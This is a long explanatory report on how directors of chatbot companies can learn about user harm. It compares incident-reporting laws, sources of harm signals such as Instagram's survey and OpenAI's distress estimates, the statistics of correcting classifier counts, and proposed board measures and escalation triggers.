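California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol on suicide and self-harm. From July 1, 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and stating how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year. The office publishes the data. A user injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

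SB 243 does not require that directors see the number of referrals, and they could learn little from it alone. The number rises when more users are in distress, but also when the company's detection software improves. It leaves out people the software missed and what happened to anyone after a referral.

The EU's AI Act instead defines a serious incident by its outcome. The definition includes a death or serious harm to a person's health that an AI system causes directly or indirectly, so one victim is enough. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems must report such incidents to national authorities within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 days if someone has died. A deployer that discovers one must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. Providers of high-risk systems must also have a procedure for making these reports, and breaching this or their other duties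 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Companies don't have to meet the EU AI Act's high-risk duties yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring, credit and education, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A general-purpose chatbot is usually in neither group, so the delay doesn't affect most chatbot conversations.

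Article 55 already places a separate duty on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sets deadlines of 10 days for reporting a death and 15 days for serious harm to health. Under the code, signatories should also assign oversight of systemic risk to a board committee or another suitable independent body, but they don't have to send that body each incident report.

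If the example company had trained such a model and offered it in the EU, the seizure might be reportable. The AI Office would hear about it within about two weeks, while the company's directors could wait sixteen weeks for their next full set of papers and then see a green line. If the company licensed the model from someone else, Article 55 would not apply to it.

Reports of child sexual abuse also go outside the company. Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026) told services to prepare for a duty to report such content to the National Crime Agency from April 7. US federal law requires online providers to send similar reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. A company could therefore send out thousands of reports of level 3 harm in a quarter without its directors learning the total.

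### The rules side by side

| Rule | Whom it binds | What must be reported | To whom and how often | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 41 | Designated services with 45 million or more monthly EU users; ChatGPT from January 2027 | Broad risks, including to health, minors and mental well-being | Management body; yearly policy review, with warnings at any time | 6% of worldwide turnover |
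| Ofcom's codes | Mainly large or multi-risk services where users share content | New kinds of illegal content and unusual increases | Most senior governance body; "regularly", plus a yearly review at large services | 10% of global revenue for breaching the Act |
| SB 53, staff disclosures | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Staff warnings about catastrophic risk or breaches of the law | Officers and directors; quarterly | Injunction and legal costs |
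| SB 53, incidents | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services; within 15 days | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar incidents | New York Department of Financial Services; within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Number of crisis referrals, and protocols | Office of Suicide Prevention; yearly from July 2027 | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
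| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Serious incidents, including a single death | National authorities; within 15 days, or 10 for a death | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | AI Office; without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

Only the DSA requires companies to report to their directors on harm that is neither illegal nor catastrophic, but this duty covers only general risks and applies to very few companies. The AI Act is better at capturing individual injuries, but companies can file the reports without their directors seeing them. The Federal Trade Commission's 2019 order on Facebook shows that a US regulator can include directors in a reporting duty, but the order binds only Facebook and concerns privacy.

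A board could fix part of this by telling management to send directors a copy of every incident report and safety figure the company sends to an authority, on the same day. The company would already have prepared them. Directors of a Delaware company would also have a legal reason to ask, since their oversight duty covers breaches of law such as a missed statutory report. The instruction would not have brought the epilepsy letter to the directors of a company that only licenses its model, because no authority was entitled to a report about it.

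## Where signals of harm come from and what each misses

A company can tell its directors only what it knows. The company learned of the man with epilepsy because his sister knew about the chatbot and wrote in. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes the death of Sophie Rottenberg, 29, who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Nobody else could have reported those conversations while she was alive.

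Every source of information about harm misses some people, and management can affect what each one shows, sometimes unintentionally. The delays below are approximate.

| Source | Usual delay | Who is missing | How management can change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| User reports and support tickets | Minutes to days | People who don't complain or don't see the harm | Design of the form and its categories |
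| Automated classifiers | Seconds to hours | People whose words the software doesn't recognise | Definitions and sensitivity |
| User surveys | Weeks to months | People who have died, left or won't answer | Choice of questions, and who sees the answers |
| Human review of random samples | Days to weeks | Most victims of rare harm | Sample size and reviewers' instructions |
| Letters from families, clinicians and police | Weeks to months | People whose chats nobody else knows about | Which department opens the letters |
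| Lawsuits and press | Months to years | People without a lawyer or a reporter | Confidential settlements |
| Public incident databases | Days to years | Anyone whose case stayed private | Withholding details |
| Staff warnings | Any time | People whose harm no employee studies | Access to data, and treatment of those who speak up |

### Complaints

Complaints arrive quickly and cost little to collect, but few people make them. Arturo Bejar, who ran user safety at Facebook until 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram, emailed the company's leaders figures on this in 2021 and later repeated them to the US Senate. According to *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), 51% of surveyed users had a bad experience on Instagram each week, 1% of those reported it, and 2% of those who reported it got the content taken down. At those rates, out of 10,000 users, 5,100 would have a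 bad experience in a week, 51 would report it, and about one would get the content taken down.

The form explains part of this. When Bejar's earlier team at Facebook rewrote its questions in words it had tested with teenagers, the share of 13- and 14-year-olds who finished the form rose from 11% to 82%. A company can therefore greatly increase or reduce the number of complaints by changing the form, even if the amount of harm stays the same. Bejar also recalls that well over 90% of the problems people reported broke no company rule, so a team that counted only violations would have discarded nearly all of them.

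Chatbot users may also not know that anything is wrong. One of the people in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* was caught up in a delusion involving ChatGPT. Someone in that position has no reason to complain until they stop believing the delusion.

### OpenAI's count of users in distress

A classifier is software that scores messages or conversations against a description of some kind of harm. It doesn't depend on complaints, so it can identify people who would never make one. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for three kinds of distress. The last column applies those estimates to the 800 million weekly users cited in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

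| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and estimated how much real traffic matched them. It called the results an initial analysis and warned that later figures might not be comparable. Because these conversations are rare, small changes in method can change the figures a lot, and a system sensitive enough to be useful will flag some people who are not in danger. The rows can't be added together because some users appear in more than one.

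These figures don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, and some of the 1.2 million who showed signs of being suicidal may have got help from it. A director would want to know how many people received a dangerous answer, but can't calculate that from the published figures. OpenAI reported that unsatisfactory answers had become 65% to 80% less frequent in real traffic, but didn't say how frequent they were before. It also reported that its new model met its standards in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide. A director can't apply the remaining 9% to the 1.2 million, because OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases for the test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives the same warning about its error rates.

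OpenAI does not appear to have updated the three rates since. In August 2026 it announced more than a billion users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026), a Chinese news report. If these are weekly users and the old rates still hold, the counts would be 700,000, 1.5 million and 1.5 million. Both assumptions are shaky, because the report doesn't specify whether the users are weekly and OpenAI has replaced its models several times.

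### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

A survey can reach people who never complain and are never flagged by a classifier. The best-documented example is Instagram's Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) survey, which Bejar drew on for his warning. Internal slides from Instagram (2024), made public as a court exhibit, show how it worked.

Between June 27 and July 8, 2021, Instagram surveyed a random sample of its users worldwide. Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded*, an interview with Bejar, reports 270,000 responses, while Malwarebytes gives a figure that is apparently a misprint for 238,000 users. The survey covered 22 problems, and each person answered questions about five of them, chosen at random. A typical question was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" People could answer that it had happened in the last seven days, earlier, or not at all. Those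 who reported recent problems then answered questions about one of them, including where it happened, how often, and whether they felt supported.

In all, 51.6% had met at least one of their five problems in the past week. The share was 54.1% at ages 13 to 15, 57.3% at 16 and 17, and 31.2% at 45 and over. These totals are less alarming than they look, because the 22 problems included seeing too many adverts and the app crashing. The answers to particular questions are more useful. For users aged 13 to 15 they were:

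| Experience | Share of users aged 13 to 15 |
|---|---|
| Saw unwanted nudity or sexual images | 19% |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 13% |
| Saw someone harm themselves or threaten to | 8% |
| Felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts | 27.4% of girls, 14.6% of boys |
| Were a target of bullying | 8.6% of girls, 14.4% of boys |

The 19% and 8% figures come from a deposition by Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, which a court filing made public in February 2026. *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude* (Rozen, 2026) reported them without a recall period. The wording matches the 2021 questions, so the figures probably also refer to the past seven days.

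Mosseri called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic", and this one had weaknesses. Instagram asked for people's age last, and only 67.5% of respondents reached that question. A spokesman for Meta, Instagram's parent company, objected that the survey never defined "unwanted advances", according to a Wall Street Journal article reposted by afridaynews as *His job was to make Instagram safe* (2023). The researchers' first estimate for unwanted advances was 24.4%, nearly twice the final 13%. Their first estimate for bullying, 21.8%, was also well above the slides' figure for either sex. A board that received the early numbers would have had good reason to distrust the next set.

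But unlike complaint counts, the survey could show a director which safety projects users had noticed. Instagram had withheld half a year of safety and well-being changes from one group of users, and the survey compared that group with everyone else. People who had the changes reported significantly less trouble with violent images and with posting pictures, and more worry about data privacy. The slides report no other significant difference.

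### How 19% and 0.03% can both be accurate

Meta published far lower numbers from its own review of content. For the last quarter of 2021, Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) put nudity and sexual activity at 0.02% to 0.03% of views on Instagram, bullying at 0.05% to 0.06%, and suicide and self-injury at no more than 0.05%. To estimate these shares, which Meta calls "prevalence", at least two reviewers judge each item in a sample of views against the company's rules, and a third settles disagreements.

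Much of the gap comes from counting views instead of people. Suppose a teenager looks at 1,000 items a week and 0.025% of all views show forbidden nudity. The chance of seeing at least one such item that week is 1 − 0.99975¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 22%. A very low rate per view can therefore mean that about one teenager in five sees forbidden nudity in a given week. In practice, some teenagers would see many such items and others none, which would lower the share who see any.

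The two methods also count different things. Meta's reviewers judged whether an image broke a rule, while users in the survey said whether they had wanted to see it. At Facebook, Bejar found that the content looked harmless to an outsider in half of the experiences teenagers rated as most intense. Sampling by views also gives little weight to private contact, such as a message to one child, because a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than one seen once (Facebook, 2019). Mosseri testified that most of the explicit images came through private messages. In the survey, 68.6% of people who had received unwanted advances named direct messages as one place where this happened.

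The accountants Ernst & Young examined Meta's figures and addressed their opinion to the board and management. They found the calculation fairly stated, but gave no opinion on the rules or on how reviewers labelled the content. Directors therefore had assurance that the arithmetic was sound, but not that the figures measured what happened to users.

Changes in method can also raise the number, and on a chart that rise would look the same as one caused by real-world events. Several rates rose in the third quarter of 2025, largely because Meta had changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By the second quarter of 2026, violent and graphic content on Instagram had risen from about 0.1% of views to about 0.15%, which Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes to real-world events.

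### Reading conversations, and the privacy problem

A chatbot company can have trained reviewers read conversations chosen at random, including ones that no user reported and no classifier flagged. This helps the company find out what the classifier misses, but it is unlikely to catch rare harm. Suppose the example company's users have 50 million conversations a week, 50 of them involve level 3 harm, and reviewers read 2,000. The chance that they read at least one of the 50 is about 0.2%.

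Reading more chats takes more staff and intrudes on users' privacy. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. Mosseri said of Instagram that "a lot of people don't want us reading their messages", and people probably tell a chatbot more than they would message a friend. Some would stop asking for help if they knew that strangers routinely read their chats.

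Companies can reduce the intrusion by using software to do the counting and giving reviewers only a small sample without names. Bejar says privacy is no reason to shut out researchers, because his team at Facebook regularly worked with outside experts without compromising it. However, a reviewer who can't identify the man with epilepsy can see that the advice was dangerous but can't find out that he had a seizure. If the company deletes chats quickly, it may also have nothing to check when a family writes months later. Surveys avoid most of these problems because nobody has to read a conversation.

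### When the model belongs to another company

A deployer that licenses its model can also miss a pattern of harm spread across the provider's customers. Suppose 40 companies use the same model and one customer of each stops taking epilepsy tablets on its advice. Each company sees a single odd error. The provider could see the pattern, but users complain to the companies whose names are on the products, so the provider may never hear that anyone was hurt. Allmendinger and colleagues note that a company may not fully know the risks that arise across the organisations providing and deploying its systems.

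The provider may also update the model or the safety filter without the deployer noticing, so a fall in flagged conversations may only mean that the filter has become less sensitive. A deployer can test for this by running the same few hundred conversations through the system every week and comparing the answers. To learn about harm at the other 39 companies, the deployer needs a contract that obliges the provider to pass on serious incidents.

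### What outsiders and employees know

Letters from families, doctors and police describe what happened to the person after the conversation, which conversation logs usually lack. They arrive late, and only if someone connects the harm to the chatbot. For example, a doctor who treats a seizure may never ask where the patient got the idea to stop taking their tablets.

Lawsuits are slower still, but they can force a company to disclose documents it would not otherwise publish. Instagram collected its survey answers in mid-2021. The slides appeared in a court file in January 2024, and the 19% figure became public in February 2026, more than four and a half years after the survey.

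Reporters can be faster. After a Telegraph reporter contacted Instagram in September 2020 about harmful search results, an employee wrote that "on search we're exposed with nowhere to hide", according to court records quoted in WCBM's *Landmark teen social media addiction trial unfolds as filings go public* (2026). Outside testers can also find a broken safeguard before anyone reports an injury. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported one such finding in October 2026. The same month, the advocacy group Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026).

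Public incident databases add less information than their size suggests. Allmendinger and colleagues drew 9,001 incidents from three of them, and about two-thirds came from one that groups news reports. The companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that the researchers studied closely. A board should treat the databases mainly as a collection of news reports, useful for learning what has gone wrong at competitors.

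Employees can explain why a reassuring number is wrong, but they depend on management for the data and for permission to share it. Bejar sent his figures to Mark Zuckerberg, who never replied. According to the same Journal article, Bejar could post a version for other staff only after removing all the survey data. "I had to write about it as a hypothetical," he said. Information can also be filtered before it reaches top executives. In *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*, Bell (2026) reported from a trial in August 2026 that Instagram employees had limited what Mosseri saw about teen safety.

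### A check that management does not control

Managers can also mislead with a true number. Mosseri wrote that more than 90% of the people who used a new Instagram safety feature had kept it on. At the 2026 trial he confirmed that only 1% to 2% of teenagers used it, and that Meta had never disclosed this, according to Michigan Public (2026). A director can detect such omissions only by consulting a second source that management didn't choose.

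The second source must also be prone to different errors from the first. Complaint counts and classifiers both depend on categories that management wrote, so a board learns little when they agree. The best independent check is probably a survey of randomly chosen users and a complete list of reported level 3 cases. An outside firm should run the survey and send the results directly to the risk committee. The committee should approve the questions, which should stay the same from year to year. Someone who isn't responsible for the product should compile the list from letters, police requests, lawsuits and press reports. The survey finds common harm, including harm that breaks no rule, and the list covers people who are too ill to answer a survey or have died.

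An outside review of random conversations would be a useful third source, mainly for testing the classifier. A staff channel would help with whatever the other sources miss. None of these is fully independent, because the company still supplies the list of users that the survey firm samples from.

Nobody seems to have tested this combination at a chatbot company. The case for it rests on Instagram's experience, where the survey exposed a problem that the audited figures did not, and on the fact that small samples usually miss rare events. The man with epilepsy would have appeared only on the list, because his sister wrote in. He was in intensive care and could not have answered a survey, and a sample of 2,000 conversations out of 50 million would almost certainly have missed his.

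## Choosing and calculating the measures directors see

Many boards now discuss AI, but few have decided what management should measure. In the *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey*, by the US National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), more than 62% of directors said they set aside time for AI at full board meetings. Only about 6% of 146 respondents had established metrics for management's reports on AI, according to NACD's *Governance Surveys*.

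The seven measures below would fit on a page or two. No company appears to use this exact set, so each is justified on the grounds that directors would miss something important without it. Prevalence here means the share of users or conversations affected in a stated period, whereas Meta reports it as a share of views.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What directors would otherwise miss |
|---|---|---|
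| Prevalence by harm type | Share of weekly users affected, corrected for classifier errors and also given as a number of people | Common harm that few people report |
| Confirmed cases by severity level | A separate count for each level, with a short account of every level 3 case | Deaths and injuries too rare to move a rate |
| Rates for minors and other vulnerable groups | Both measures above, repeated for each group | Harm growing in a small group |
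| Time from first signal to fix | Days from the earliest report to a working fix, with unfixed problems listed by age | Slow responses to known problems |
| Share of cases found by outsiders first | Confirmed cases that a user, relative, reporter or lawyer raised before the company noticed, divided by all confirmed cases | Weak detection |
| Repeat harms after a fix | Confirmed cases with the same cause as one that management reported fixed | Fixes that don't work |
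| Safety proposals declined | A list giving the date, the reason and who decided | Risks that management chose to accept |

Directors should see confirmed cases of harm alongside prevalence figures, which often count warning signs rather than people who were hurt. Microsoft researchers Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* that a company cannot monitor psychological harm directly, because it depends on the person and may build up over many conversations. They instead detect eight kinds of chatbot behaviour that could lead to harm, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting itself as better than human company.

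The time to fix a problem should be measured from the first signal, even if nobody recognised the signal at the time. Suppose the example company fixes nine problems in ten days each and leaves a tenth open for 200 days. The average for closed problems is ten days and excludes the tenth, so open problems need their own list.

The list of declined proposals is the only measure that shows directors management's decisions rather than their results. If the safety team asked to stop the chatbot from advising people to give up prescribed medicine, and the head of product refused because users might find the warnings annoying, the other six measures would not change until someone was hurt. The list should cover proposals from safety staff about level 2 and level 3 harm. A proposal that management has "deferred" for more than a quarter should count as declined, or the list will probably stay empty.

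### Why totals need denominators

A count of harm can rise because the product became more dangerous, because more people used it, or because more people reported what happened. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates the first two causes for US conversations in which people sought help from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It estimates that these conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but fell as a share of the total from 60% to 33%.

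These figures are rough because the researchers applied OpenAI's published rates to every other chatbot. Their uncertainty model gave only 59% weight to the conclusion that use was rising while harm per conversation fell. But the example shows why directors need both the rate and the count. Safeguards seem to have improved, since the rate fell, yet the count suggests that 1.6 million more conversations went badly than the year before. Mengesha and colleagues warn that cases they label "mitigating", as they did this one, can still involve large and growing harm.

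The reported rate of harm also depends on the denominator. Suppose 200,000 of the example company's users ask about prescribed medicine in a week and 400 get dangerous advice. That is 0.2% of the people who asked, but 0.004% of all users, and management could truthfully report either figure. Mengesha and colleagues recommend defining the question in advance by stating who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts and over what period. The board's committee should approve that wording and keep it unchanged.

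### How averages and indices hide deaths

The most common kinds of abuse are usually not the most severe, as TSPA's *Implementing Safety by Design*, a training guide for people who work in online safety, points out, which is why a complaint rate can fall while level 3 cases rise. A weighted index is supposed to solve this by making grave cases count for more. Here is one for the example company, with weights of 1, 10 and 100 for the three severity levels:

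| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter | 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 2,200 |
| This quarter | 800 | 80 | 5 | 2,100 |

The index improved while the gravest cases more than doubled. If level 3 had a weight of 1,000, the index would have risen 65% for the same cases. Whether the index rises or falls therefore depends on the chosen weight, and with the weights in the table, preventing 100 insults offsets one death. Weights do less damage when a company uses them to rank individual incidents, as *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) proposes, because other cases can't then offset a grave one.

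Averages across users have a similar effect. Suppose 12,500 of the example company's users receive dangerous advice each week, and 2,500 of them are among its 500,000 minors. The next quarter, the number of affected minors doubles to 5,000 and the number of affected adults falls from 10,000 to 7,500. Overall prevalence stays at 0.125%, although the rate for minors has risen from 0.5% to 1%. *The Watchtower Imperative* gives another reason for separate baselines for adults and adolescents, because longer sessions might indicate healthy use by adults but growing dependence among adolescents. The company may not know everyone's age, so it should also report the share of users whose age it is guessing.

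### Correcting a classifier's count

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else it correctly leaves alone. The flagged share of users is therefore:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives the correction:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

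Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for language models that label other models' output.

Suppose the example company's classifier flags 0.30% of its 10 million weekly users for dangerous advice. The classifier's sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 99.8%. The formula gives a true rate of 0.001 / 0.798, or about 0.125%. The second column shows the result if specificity is really 99.75%.

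| | Specificity 99.8% | Specificity 99.75% |
|---|---|---|
| Users flagged | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Estimated real cases | 12,500 | 6,300 |
| Flags that are real | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| False flags | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Real cases missed | 2,500 | 1,300 |

Even in the better case, only a third of the flags are real. A difference of 0.05 percentage points in specificity halves the estimate, and at 99.7% specificity the estimate falls to zero. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of harm to pregnant women in police crash reports, warns that when about one record in a thousand is a real case, a corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is nearly perfect. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, an image-sharing site. If 0.1% of items are harmful,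 wrongly flagging just 0.1% of the harmless ones makes about half of all flags false.

The company would have to check about 31,000 unaffected users to measure specificity to within 0.05 percentage points. Even then, the estimate could lie anywhere between about 6,300 and 18,800 people.

Checking the flags themselves takes less work. If reviewers read 400 randomly chosen flags and find that a third are real, the true share among all flags is probably between 29% and 38%. Multiplying that share by the 30,000 flags and dividing by the 80% sensitivity gives between about 10,700 and 14,200 people. Directors should see a range like this rather than a single number.

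Sensitivity is harder to check because it depends on cases the classifier missed. In the example, about one in 4,000 unflagged users is a missed case, so reading chats at random would find very few. Pinterest samples suspicious items more often, then gives each one less weight so that the total isn't exaggerated. Across three policy areas, Dobi and colleagues found 6 to 11 times as many violating items this way for the same amount of labelling. A chatbot company could do the same with conversations that fell just short of being flagged.

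Without such checks, a low flag rate is weak evidence that defects are rare. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in automated transaction agents. When such a judge reports no defects, nobody can put a limit on the true defect rate without independent data from people. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a judge's measured error rates on a different model assumes the judge performs equally well on both. A company that replaces its chatbot's model therefore has to measure the judge's error rates again.

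Test results can also look better than performance in real use. Akpinar and colleagues report that 86% of their best detector's flags were correct, averaged across the eight behaviours, and that it found 76% of the real examples. But they built the test to contain many examples of each behaviour. In ordinary conversations, where the behaviours are rarer, a larger share of the detector's flags would probably be false.

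### No cases found, and other small numbers

Suppose reviewers read a week of conversations from 3,000 randomly chosen users and find no harm. If the true prevalence were 0.1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The sample therefore cannot rule out a prevalence of up to about 0.1%, which would be 10,000 of the example company's users. In general, when a random sample of *n* people contains no cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the prevalence is about 3/*n*. Drug safety researchers call this the rule of three.

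The rule also applies to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If 150 of the 3,000 users are minors, the limit for minors is 2%. With 500,000 minors on the service, that is 10,000 people. This equals the limit for all users, so everyone harmed could be a minor. Reviewers would need a clean sample of 300,000 users to lower the limit for all users to 100 people.

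*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many people they studied and for how long. If the example company's reviewers recognise only half the cases they read, the limit doubles to 20,000 people. "We found no cases" should never appear in a board paper without the sample size and the limit.

Small counts also vary a lot by chance. If a company averages three level 3 cases a quarter, it will see five or more in about 18% of quarters even when nothing has changed. A rise from two to five doesn't prove the product is getting worse, although each case still needs investigating. A control chart shows the range within which a figure normally varies.

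*Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, a study of eight Australian hospitals, reports complaints that coloured dashboards sent directors red flags over ordinary variation. In *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions*, Kudrna, Bird and colleagues (2022) examined 6,287 charts in English hospitals' board papers. Control charts rose from 7% to 21% of all charts at ten hospitals whose directors and analysts had short training, compared with a rise from 0.6% to 1.2% at ten similar hospitals without it. The researchers did not assign hospitals at random or measure whether directors made better decisions, but the result suggests that short training can improve the charts a company's board sees.

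### How measures go wrong, and how to check them

A change in a measure's definition can look like a change in harm. In 2025 the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) received more than 1.5 million reports of child sexual exploitation linked to generative AI, up from 67,000 in 2024. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* says that 1.1 million of them came from Amazon and contained no actionable information. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, cites a Bloomberg report that Amazon had found known images of real victims while scanning data for training its models. Reading the total as a surge in AI-generated abuse images would have been a serious mistake. When a definition changes, management should apply the old and new versions to the same conversations and show the board both results. Pinterest keeps dated versions of its policies and periodically relabels old samples so that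 the figures stay comparable.

Retraining a classifier can also raise the number of flags when harm has not increased. If the example company's specificity falls from 99.8% to 99.75% after retraining while prevalence stays at 0.125%, flags rise by 17%, from 30,000 to 35,000. The company should run the old and new versions side by side for several weeks and test each on a fixed set of conversations that experts have labelled.

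Dobi and colleagues treat a sudden rise in estimated harm as suspect until they have relabelled the same items and experts have checked the ones that affected the result most. This is sensible, because items wrongly flagged as harmful tend to push estimates of rare harm upwards. But a company that checks only rises will miss errors that make its record look better than it is, so directors should ask for the same check on sudden falls.

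Reports can drop because reporting has become harder. In 2019 Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation carried in part by Fox Business (*Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*). The Journal found that this made Facebook's automated detection look more successful than it was. It also found that the company had added "friction" to the reporting process, as quoted by Slashdot.

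If software finds 150 violations and users report another 50, the software found 75% of the total. If the reporting form is then made harder to use and user reports fall to 20, the software's share rises to 88% even though it finds no more violations. Facebook employees estimated in March 2021 that automated systems were removing posts responsible for only 3% to 5% of hate speech views. Facebook (2021) replied that it publishes prevalence so that people can judge the company by how much hate speech users see.

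The proposed share of cases found by outsiders has the same weakness, because it also falls when complaining becomes harder. Management should therefore count cases from letters, lawsuits and the press separately, since moving a complaint button doesn't affect them. Searching public posts would help too. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes software that sorts people's reports of AI harm on social media as soon as they are posted, without waiting for news coverage or incident databases.

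Management should also record every change to the complaint form and show how many people opened it and how many completed it. Prevalence provides a second, rough comparison for complaint numbers. At Pinterest, it correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, so a gap between the two is a reason to ask questions but does not prove a fault.

Setting a target for a harm measure can reward staff for finding less harm. The World Economic Forum's *Making a Difference* (2024) cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2025) shows how this can happen. Meta knew that Japanese regulators were searching its public library of adverts for scams. Its staff identified the most popular search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam adverts they found. Internal documents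 said this work was aimed at "prevalence perception". Within months, according to a memo, staff had found fewer than 100 scam adverts in a week and none in the last four days.

Meta replied that deleting an advert from the library also removes it from its platforms, and that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year. Even if both statements are true, they do not show how many scams users still saw. The test did not cover scams that would appear under other search terms, and user reports can fall for reasons other than a drop in scams. Companies can fix this by sampling at random from what users actually saw, and by having internal audit or an outside firm draw the sample without telling the team whose work it tests.

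Reports to directors should always show the number of signals reviewed beside the number of cases confirmed. If reviewers confirm 30 cases from 300 signals in one quarter and 15 from 150 in the next, the number of cases has halved only because the company reviewed half as many signals.

### How the set compares with published ones

The closest published match is the World Economic Forum's list of about 30 metrics, which platforms, regulators and researchers helped to write. The metrics cover the impact on people, the risk of harm and the company's processes. They include severity, breakdowns by age, response times and how the company detected each problem. None of them covers harm that recurs after a fix or safety proposals that management declined. The Forum advises each online service to choose the metrics that suit it, and did not intend the list as a report for directors.

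Other sets of measures track activity more than harm. Torkestani and Mansouri (2025), in *SCOR*, propose that groups of organisations using AI track how many partners have adopted an ethical charter, how many staff have been trained, how many important projects have had an ethics review, and how many breaches they have resolved. The example company could have scored 100% on the first three in the quarter when the man had his seizure. These figures may help managers run a safety programme, but directors can learn little from them about whether it works.

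*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) calls for chatbot companies to report to state attorneys general their false positive and false negative rates and how long they take to hand users over to other help. The error rates belong beside every prevalence figure that directors see, because they are needed to correct the figure. Handover times are useful for crises that the chatbot recognises, but they would not have helped a man who calmly followed its bad advice.

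Duckett's *What information should a hospital board receive about hospital quality?* proposed roughly 70 additional indicators for hospital boards in the Australian state of Victoria. We suggest only seven measures because a board could not discuss 70 in a quarterly meeting. But Duckett was right that directors struggle to tell how their organisation compares with others. In a 2012 survey, virtually every board member who answered thought their hospital's care was at least as good as the state's typical standard, which cannot be true of every hospital. Directors of chatbot companies would find this comparison even harder, because companies publish few comparable figures. Pinterest, for example, has described in detail how it measures prevalence but keeps the levels confidential.

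## Setting the triggers for telling the board between meetings

Quarterly reports suit harms that change slowly and that the company can correct later. They are too slow for deaths and grave injuries, because people keep using the product that caused the first one. If level 3 cases, the gravest kind, double from four to eight a month at the example company at the start of a sixteen-week wait for board papers, about fifteen extra people are harmed before directors read about the change. Some products cause harm even faster. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that, at the peak, people used Grok to make about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. At that rate, users would make about 160,000 in a day.

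An escalation trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that requires someone to inform the board or its committee within a set time. Without one, a manager has to judge whether bad news is serious enough to interrupt the directors, and the news often reflects badly on that manager.

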